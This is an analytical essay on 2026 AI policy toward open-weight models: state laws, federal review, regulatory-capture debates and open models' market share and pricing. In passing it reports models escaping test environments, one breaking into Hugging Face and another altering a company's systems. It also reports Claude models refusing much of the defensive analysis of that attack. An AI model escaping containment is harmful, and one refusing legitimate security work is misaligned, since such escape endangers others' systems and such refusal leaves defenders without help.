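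David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of promoting state rules that hurt start-ups. These three laws give little support to his accusation, since they don't affect a company like the start-up and they fine only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the EU law could hurt a small open-weight developer, because its systemic-risk rules have no revenue threshold.

### Federal orders and commitments in 2026

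Federal policy changed quickly in 2026, and much of the change happened in private. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

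On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, because a lab that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

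Anthropic's customers lost access without breaking any of its terms. The order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private. If it had published them, the department could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but not people from using the copies they already had.

In August the administration finished its review framework and decided not to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports, based on leaked details, that the framework covers the cyber abilities of closed, "state-of-the-art" models that could threaten national security, and leaves out open-weight models. Nobody outside the process can check how the framework defines "state of the art". The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

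Companies then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have published weights, so the accord covers some companies that release open models, even if the review doesn't cover those models.

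### Should the review include open weights?

The administration hasn't explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests that officials may think a review would achieve little, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. It also suggests that they want more American companies to compete with Chinese open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said the administration is "extremely interested" in building American open source. Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies had also campaigned for open models that summer.

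The argument in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports leaving open models out of the review, though the paper doesn't discuss the review itself. It warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed laboratories at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones. It also argues that open models can improve security, citing an example from July 2026. Two OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help analyse the attack, but both refused much of the work because they treated studying an exploit like launching one. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

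The example is a good reason to have open models, but a weaker reason not to test them, because a model that can analyze an attack may also be able to help carry one out.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a ban on open models but wants the government's risk review to include them. He argues that a model's risks in ordinary use don't depend on whether its developer publishes the weights. Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but didn't reach anyone else's systems. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in a rule that would require testing for version 1.1 but exempt version 1.2 because Meta releases its weights.

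He answers the point about removable safeguards by saying that people can also strip them from closed models, such as through fine-tuning. They can, but a closed model's developer can refuse the fine-tuning job or shut off the altered model. A better answer is that the review reportedly measures what models can do. Testers can remove a model's safeguards themselves and then measure how well it finds and exploits software flaws, much as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. The results would be most useful for an open model, because its developer cannot recall it after release.

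After a bad result, officials could ask an American developer to delay or withhold the weights, but a Chinese developer could ignore them. MacCarthy accepts that a review wouldn't have much force without a ban on dangerous models. If only American open models faced the review, American developers might release later than Chinese ones without making dangerous weights much harder to find. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the review short and predictable, but it doesn't justify exempting an American model that would be the most capable open model in the world, since no foreign model could immediately replace it.

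### Claude models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. He also thought a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and that these models therefore also fall below the threshold under the state laws' counting rules.

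This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the state laws. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Mythos and Fable may be among them. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reports have to cover only frontier models, so Anthropic could release a very capable Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without having to include it in any of them.

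Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the problem to grow. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares ways of tracking progress, and the Chinese technology site 机器之心 summarises his argument about compute in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in ability, so a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10^26 operations. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments and for generating training data, but the state thresholds don't appear to count that, or the training of a teacher model that the developer distils into a smaller student.

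A small company could therefore publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities and have no obligations under any of the state laws. The EU is better prepared because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between those figures. The start-up with $40 million in revenue would presumably remain exempt, since the proposal is for large developers. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, but a lower threshold might not have changed that, because most of the state laws' categories of critical safety incident require a death,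 an injury or a catastrophe.

Regulators could measure ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that such limits would have applied to the wrong models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, scored 149. Kaplan would combine loss with ability tests, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and evaluators who work inside the laboratory.

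Ability tests have an advantage for open models because anyone can repeat them on the published weights, while outsiders usually have to trust the developer's figure for training compute. But someone may fine-tune an open model to do better after its release, so a low score at launch is less reassuring than it would be for a closed model. California must begin annual reviews of its definitions by 1 January 2027, and its Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

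## Are closed laboratories seeking rules that shut out open models?

Anthropic supports many of the rules that apply to it and has proposed making some of them stricter. Since 2025 its critics have called this regulatory capture, and many of them think the real target is open-weight models. Part of that accusation is easy to check, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their requests to the US government in writing.

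### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his view that regulation is generally "designed and operated primarily for" the regulated industry's benefit. Stigler also thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects, which would mean that a rule that helps large firms was intended to help them.

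Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject the inference that an industry has captured its regulator because it gains from a rule. Almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, and an industry can gain by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or because a rule that serves the public also suits it. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture should define the public interest in terms that others could dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and that deliberate pressure from the industry caused much of the move.

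One of their examples shows how hard that standard is to meet. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, but Olney was only predicting what the commission would do. A similar memo from an AI laboratory would be embarrassing and good evidence of motive, but people would still have to look at what the regulators did.

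Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if an industry has weakened a rule that still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule or with a completely new one. Proof that Anthropic had shaped a testing law in its own favour might therefore be a reason to repair the law and keep it.

An industry can also capture policy by getting rules that are too lax. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. One of the three said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already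 do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. The interviews came a year before DeepSeek released R1, when closed laboratories had less to fear from open models.

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against making that accusation while the debate continues. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. History does little to settle the question. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is prone to capture because it changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than their regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors, though they have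 often used existing rules to their advantage.

Intent is the hardest part to prove, but the rules a company asks for give some clues. A company that wants to shut out rivals will tend to ask for rules that burden them more than itself, while one that sincerely wants safety should sometimes ask for rules that burden it too, and keep asking when the politics change. These clues aren't conclusive, because a rule can cost the company that asked for it a lot of money and still cost its rivals more, and a company may ask for the same rules for years simply because its commercial interests haven't changed.

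### What the laboratories asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on the AI Action Plan, which it published that July. OpenAI's submission, signed by its vice-president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), mostly asked for relief from regulation. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share what they knew with the federal government in return for protection from liability and from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. Start-ups could have joined the partnership too, so this part of the proposal would not have hurt American open-weight developers. If it was an attempt at regulatory capture, it was the kind that most of Wei's experts feared, in which companies win weaker rules.

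OpenAI was evidently more worried about Chinese models than about open ones. Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei and called it "state-controlled". He also listed possible security rules for data centres in friendly countries, including bans on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) made this sound like a general ban, but it was one possible condition for running certain data centres. It could still have removed a cheaper competitor from those data centres at no cost to OpenAI. Lehane also called the choice between open and closed models a "false choice" and wrote that developers abroad should have open models readily available.

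Anthropic (2025) had sent its submission a week earlier and wanted the government to do more. It asked officials to keep the AI Safety Institute and build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, the law should require "developers like Anthropic" to test for them. It gave R1 as an example of why testing mattered. R1 had no dangerous abilities of its own, but in Anthropic's tests it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user was obviously malicious.

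Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on chip exports. It asked for limits on the H20, a chip introduced for sale to China, and suggested lowering the number of H100 chips that buyers in many countries could order without a licence. That limit was then just under 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million.

In the one line of its submission that bears directly on open weights, Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". A closed laboratory could comply with such a rule fairly easily, because it doesn't give its weights to customers. Posting weights for anyone to download exports them to every country at once, so a restriction that covered published weights would stop a developer from publishing them. But Anthropic said it aimed to keep advanced models away from adversaries, which might only mean preventing the transfer of closed models' weights, and the detailed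 measures that follow are about chips. The recommendation is the closest either company came to asking for a rule against open weights, but it is too vague to show that Anthropic wanted one.

Public submissions show only what a company is willing to ask for openly. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and the study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Private meetings leave much less of a record. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

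### State bills and lobbying in 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but it did not report either company asking for a limit on publishing weights. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that developers can't revoke or update weights after release. OpenAI's spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models, without explaining how it would work. OpenAI also warned about distillation. Supporters of open models told Axios that if officials treat distillation as theft, they may restrict models whose developers never did it.

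The two companies disagreed more openly in Massachusetts. Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. OpenAI had asked the federal government in 2025 to override state laws of this kind, so supporting one was a change. But backing a weaker bill can also be a way to keep a stronger one from passing.

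Anthropic would have had to pay for the tests it supported, but it already tests its models, so the extra work might have been smaller for Anthropic than for a rival starting from nothing. Its proposal to lower the compute threshold for large developers is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic expects to be among the companies most affected by the change.

### The case for open weights in the July letter

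Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 that month led to reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open models. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia organised and Microsoft also published. More than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed it.

The signatories note that open-source software supports most of the internet and argue that open weights can do the same for AI. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They can use cheap, specialised models for routine work and save the expensive ones for hard problems. The signatories also predict that more competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and application developers will lower prices.

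Open models also let customers keep their data, adapt a model to their needs, run it where they like and avoid depending on one supplier. Some of the signatories had experience of that dependence. Anthropic had stopped OpenClaw and OpenCode from using its subscriptions, and Cognition had bought Windsurf after Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude.

On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of what they release and modified copies are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and defenders need models that are just as good. Closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them gives a country "single points of failure". The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for the point about defenders, since the company's staff turned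 to an open model after closed ones refused to help.

The letter claims more broadly that openness may make AI safer because more people can find and fix flaws. This claim relies too heavily on the comparison with software, because nobody can find the cause of a dangerous behaviour by reading a model's weights.

The letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique and distinguishes it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which it would address through targeted legal and commercial measures. It doesn't specify which efforts are unlawful. Anthropic and Moonshot would probably disagree about that, and the vagueness made the letter easier for a company like OpenAI to sign. The signatories also want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

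OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, were not on the first list of signatories but signed over the weekend. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* called it the only frontier laboratory to decline.

### Amodei's reply

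Amodei answered on Monday 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI stronger than America's and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do with a model it trained in secret and never published. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models might make such attacks more likely, but that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent them, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which had never been his goal.

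He asked for three other measures instead.

| Request | Who would bear most of the cost | Cost to Anthropic | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop smuggling | Chinese developers, who make the leading open models, and chip sellers such as Nvidia | No obvious direct cost | Amodei's January 2025 essay and the March 2025 submission |
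| Act against industrial-scale distillation | Developers that train on closed models' answers | None; it would protect Anthropic's products | Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in February 2026 |
| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Every developer near the frontier | Testing and possible delays for its own models | In March 2025, only if evidence showed critical risks |

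Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the plan but still called for strict export controls on chips and for transparency standards. This position hurt Anthropic politically, since Amodei had already said the administration was upset with the company over export controls. The controls would also slow some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, so its record is consistent with both sincere belief in them and commercial self-interest.

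The request on distillation is the weakest evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because it asks the government to protect the company's product from imitation. Amodei's security argument for the request may still be right. He wrote that distillation weakens the export controls by letting Chinese developers get better models from a limited supply of chips.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, "at least for some use cases". He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He did not mention Anthropic's 2025 request for export restrictions on some weights. That request is consistent with his denial that Anthropic wanted to ban open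 models as a category, but restricting the most capable ones could have a similar effect at the frontier.

### Could testing work as a ban?

In the headline of his reply to Amodei, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He argues that distillation is a form of learning, much like training a model on books, and that punishing it would damage American AI development.

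Mandatory testing is a harder case, because its effect depends on what happens to a model that fails. Suppose testers ask whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A closed model with that ability might pass because its filters block the request, while an equally capable open model might fail because anyone could remove its safeguards. If models that failed could not be released, the rule would keep open models above a certain level of ability off the market, even if nobody had designed it for that purpose. Whether that served the public would depend on how dangerous the ability was.

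The effect on open models also depends heavily on which models officials require to be tested. If they required a test for any model as capable as today's best closed models, the best open models would probably need one within a few months, given how closely they have followed. Other developers' open models would reach that level later, and eventually many would need a test. If officials tested only the few strongest models at any given time, most open models would never need one.

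Amodei answered some of this in his post. He favoured exempting less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. He didn't say what test result should stop a release. He also accepted that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. Until China joined, American open-weight developers would have to wait for test results while Chinese ones could release their models at once.

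### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

In August, on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker had the remark second-hand, so it is poor evidence of Amodei's plans. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that only it could easily follow.

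Amodei replied in a long post on X over the weekend of 15 August. He thought that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views were too simple. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His examples were exemptions for less capable models and for companies with low revenue or training spending. He also wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but argued that those models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power because they need so much computing. He blamed the public's hostility to AI on a lack of trust. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes him as saying people suspect that companies or governments are "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

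The three state laws on frontier models fit Amodei's description, since their heaviest duties apply only to large companies. His own July proposal fits it less well, because he wanted tests for all sufficiently capable models and mentioned no exemption based on revenue. A small company that published a very capable model would therefore need to have it tested too. That makes sense for safety, because a model is just as dangerous whoever releases it, but it burdens small competitors.

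Sacks answered that a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. He argued that models would queue for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's own side considers it too powerful to leave in a few hands. A few days later Sacks criticised proposals for a regulator like FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) lists Amodei and Altman among the supporters of such a regulator.

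Kahn defended regulation by pointing to restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite its food safety and labour rules, and he argued that the public is better off with those rules even though big chains find them easier to follow. He also noted that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content.

Kahn is right that safety rules need not destroy competition, but restaurants cost less to open than frontier laboratories, and their new dishes don't need federal testing. His Chinese examples also don't answer Sacks, who was worried about tests before release. But Sacks didn't estimate how long the queues would be. A deadline for the testers would deal with much of his complaint, and a delay would hold up Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'. If the industry runs a FINRA-style body, the largest laboratories could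 greatly influence its tests, which is a better reason to worry about capture than the queues are.

### What the letter's backers stand to gain

The companies that signed the July letter have interests of their own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, all signed. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that Nvidia benefits if many companies train and run models, because each might then stay too small to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion and admits that his own research depends on open models.

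Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models, so a ban would take away part of their business. The letter's request for more computing power for start-ups and researchers could also bring new customers to cloud companies and chip makers. Artzi points out that even Hugging Face, which presents itself as a champion of openness, makes its money from a platform for sharing models and data.

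Firms that buy models want low prices and a choice of suppliers. The head of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would be an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The buyers' interest is probably the closest to the public's, because they can pass lower costs on to their customers. But these firms would bear little of the harm if a stranger used an open model in an attack.

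The letter requires little of its signatories. It doesn't commit them to testing, incident reports or even publishing any weights, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their best models closed. OpenAI signed within days of Axios reporting that it was warning policymakers about open models. Nvidia has been more consistent, arguing for openness since at least 2025, but that position has served its commercial interests throughout.

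Supporters of open models can also push policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from the Act's requirements. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that signed the July letter, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy". One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

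### What the documents support

These documents don't show OpenAI or Anthropic asking for a general ban on open weights. OpenAI mainly sought lighter obligations for itself and tougher treatment of Chinese models. Anthropic asked for some rules that would cost it money and others that would mostly hurt its competitors. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing could shut out some open models, but only if lawmakers set a standard those models can't meet.

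To prove capture, critics must also show that policy has moved away from the public interest. So far, US federal policy has mostly favoured open models, so any attempt by Anthropic to capture the federal government has had little success. The administration endorsed open models in its Action Plan and reportedly left them out of its security review, while its June 2026 export order took Anthropic's best models off the market.

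None of this shows why the companies hold their views. Amodei may sincerely fear what people could do with powerful open models and also expect to earn more if there are fewer of them. The text of a testing law would be better evidence than either side's account of his motives, especially if a laboratory had lobbied for a standard that no published model could meet and opposed a workable alternative.

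## How much market power do open models take from closed laboratories?

A company has market power if it can charge well above its costs without losing its customers. This power lasts only if customers find it hard to leave or rivals find it hard to enter. A high price alone doesn't prove market power, because a laboratory has to recover the cost of training a model as well as the cost of running it. Better evidence is how good the best open substitute is, how many customers switch to it, and whether closed laboratories cut their prices when it appears.

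Open models give customers a much cheaper option for routine work. They take less market power from closed laboratories on the hardest work, where the best open model of late 2026 cost about as much as some closed ones.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

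To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. It counts the days since then and averages these daily lags over the whole period. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It considers an open model to have caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of those samples.

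That test is generous, and if Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag in 2026 would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is between GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 in November 2025. Closed laboratories had therefore passed K2.6's level roughly five to eight months before its release.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves. The first reason matters more to buyers, because they can't buy the unreleased models.

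The lag also depends on the skill. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks and found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the cybersecurity gap. It also lists a seven-month lag at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture.

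These estimates use different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. But they suggest that a closed laboratory usually has less than a year to charge for a new ability before customers can download an open model with a similar one.

### Kimi K3's performance and price

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and tracks their prices, scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index. That put it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. The best open model until then, GLM-5.2, had scored 51. K3 came first in a test of automating business software, but it gave false answers more often than K2.6, with a hallucination rate of 51% compared with 39%.

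Axios wrote that the release had "reset the AI race overnight". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more measured, estimating in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he thought K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and noted that its preliminary Epoch score fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models.

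K3 differed from earlier open models more in price than in score. Epoch had estimated that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, but K3 cost nearly as much as one of the two closed models that scored higher. The table gives the average cost per task in the Artificial Analysis index, a measure that accounts for how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Weights | Cost per task, July 2026 |
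|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.04 |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) draws the same contrast between the two releases and concludes that Moonshot did not offer K3 as a discount substitute. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. K3 is much larger and costs more to run, but Moonshot also had more demand than it could serve. After an earlier release, K2.5, some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access to Moonshot's computing power, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

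Publishing K3's weights let a few other hosts undercut Moonshot. Morph charges $2.50 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, compared with Moonshot's $3 and $15. The discount is small, and K3's licence may be part of the reason. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement, and Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has been seeking a share of American cloud companies' revenue from the model. A host that has to pay Moonshot can't cut its price to the cost of the hardware. Moonshot has therefore kept some of the pricing power that a developer gives up under a permissive licence.

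In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more reinforcement learning, priced at $2 and $10. Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. He said no open model had ever scored so well against the frontier. Moonshot had published the weights by 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

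Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in its index, which changed the models' order. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model a score of 50 on the new index, while K3.1 Pro has 46. Neither model had changed, so a buyer shouldn't put much weight on a lead of two or three points. Within days of the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, Anthropic brought out Claude Fable 5.2, which beats Fable 5.1 on every benchmark where Anthropic compares the two.

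K3.1 Pro is far ahead of the other open models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, gave the second-best, Tencent's Hy4, a score of 35, 11 points below K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro was only 4 points behind Fable 5.1. Near the frontier, competition from open models comes mostly from one company, which could keep its next model closed.

### Downloads, tokens and spending

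Good substitutes only weaken a laboratory if customers use them, and the main ways of measuring use give very different answers.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads and those from American developers just under 16%. These figures help compare open developers with each other, but they don't measure competition with closed models, which can't be downloaded. They also don't measure how much each model is used, because an automated system fetching the same file again for a test counts the same as a company downloading a model it will use for a year.

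Tokens are a better measure of how much work models do. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Open models' share of tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. More than half of the open models' tokens were for role-play, including games and interactive fiction, so most open-model use did not take business from laboratories that sell to banks and software companies. Users also responded weakly to price, as models that were 10% cheaper had about 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

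OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. The data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which probably makes open models look more popular than they are. They also leave out self-hosted models, which has the opposite effect.

Nagle and Yue (2025) combined OpenRouter data with benchmark scores in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They found that closed models had 80% of the tokens and cost users about six times as much on average, even though open models reached around 90% of closed models' performance at release. Because of this price difference, open models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. If open models cost $1 per million tokens and closed ones $6, then 100 million tokens split 20 to 80 would bring in $20 for open models and $480 for closed ones, leaving open models with 4% of the revenue.

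Nagle and Yue then estimated the effect of moving users from each closed model to an open one that was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, where one existed. Average prices would fall by over 70%, and customers worldwide would have saved about $25 billion in 2025. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that benchmarks measure what buyers need and that OpenRouter's customers resemble everyone else, but even a fraction of that sum would be a large saving for customers to miss.

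Surveys of large companies show even less switching. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of about 500 American decision-makers by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, put open models' share of enterprise use at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it has reason to welcome that result. The survey came out seven months before K3, when the best open models were weaker.

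A company that runs an open model on its own servers may appear once in the download count and never in the token or spending figures, because it pays for hardware and staff rather than for the model. All the spending estimates therefore understate how much open models are used. The error is probably small for the largest models. Outlook Business cites reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure, because of the computing cost.

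### Why buyers keep paying for closed models

For many companies, the price of a model is small compared to the cost of its mistakes. Fable 5 cost $1.81 more per task than K3 in the Artificial Analysis tests. If a failed task takes an employee half an hour to fix, at $60 an hour, each failure costs $30. Fable 5 would then be worth its higher price if it failed on about six fewer tasks in every hundred than K3. For a task that both models nearly always get right, such as sorting customer emails, the company would gain little by paying more.

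Speed can matter as well. Artificial Analysis found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5 on a test of long office assignments. K3 wrote more tokens, took more turns and ran on a slower service, so a faster host would close only part of the gap.

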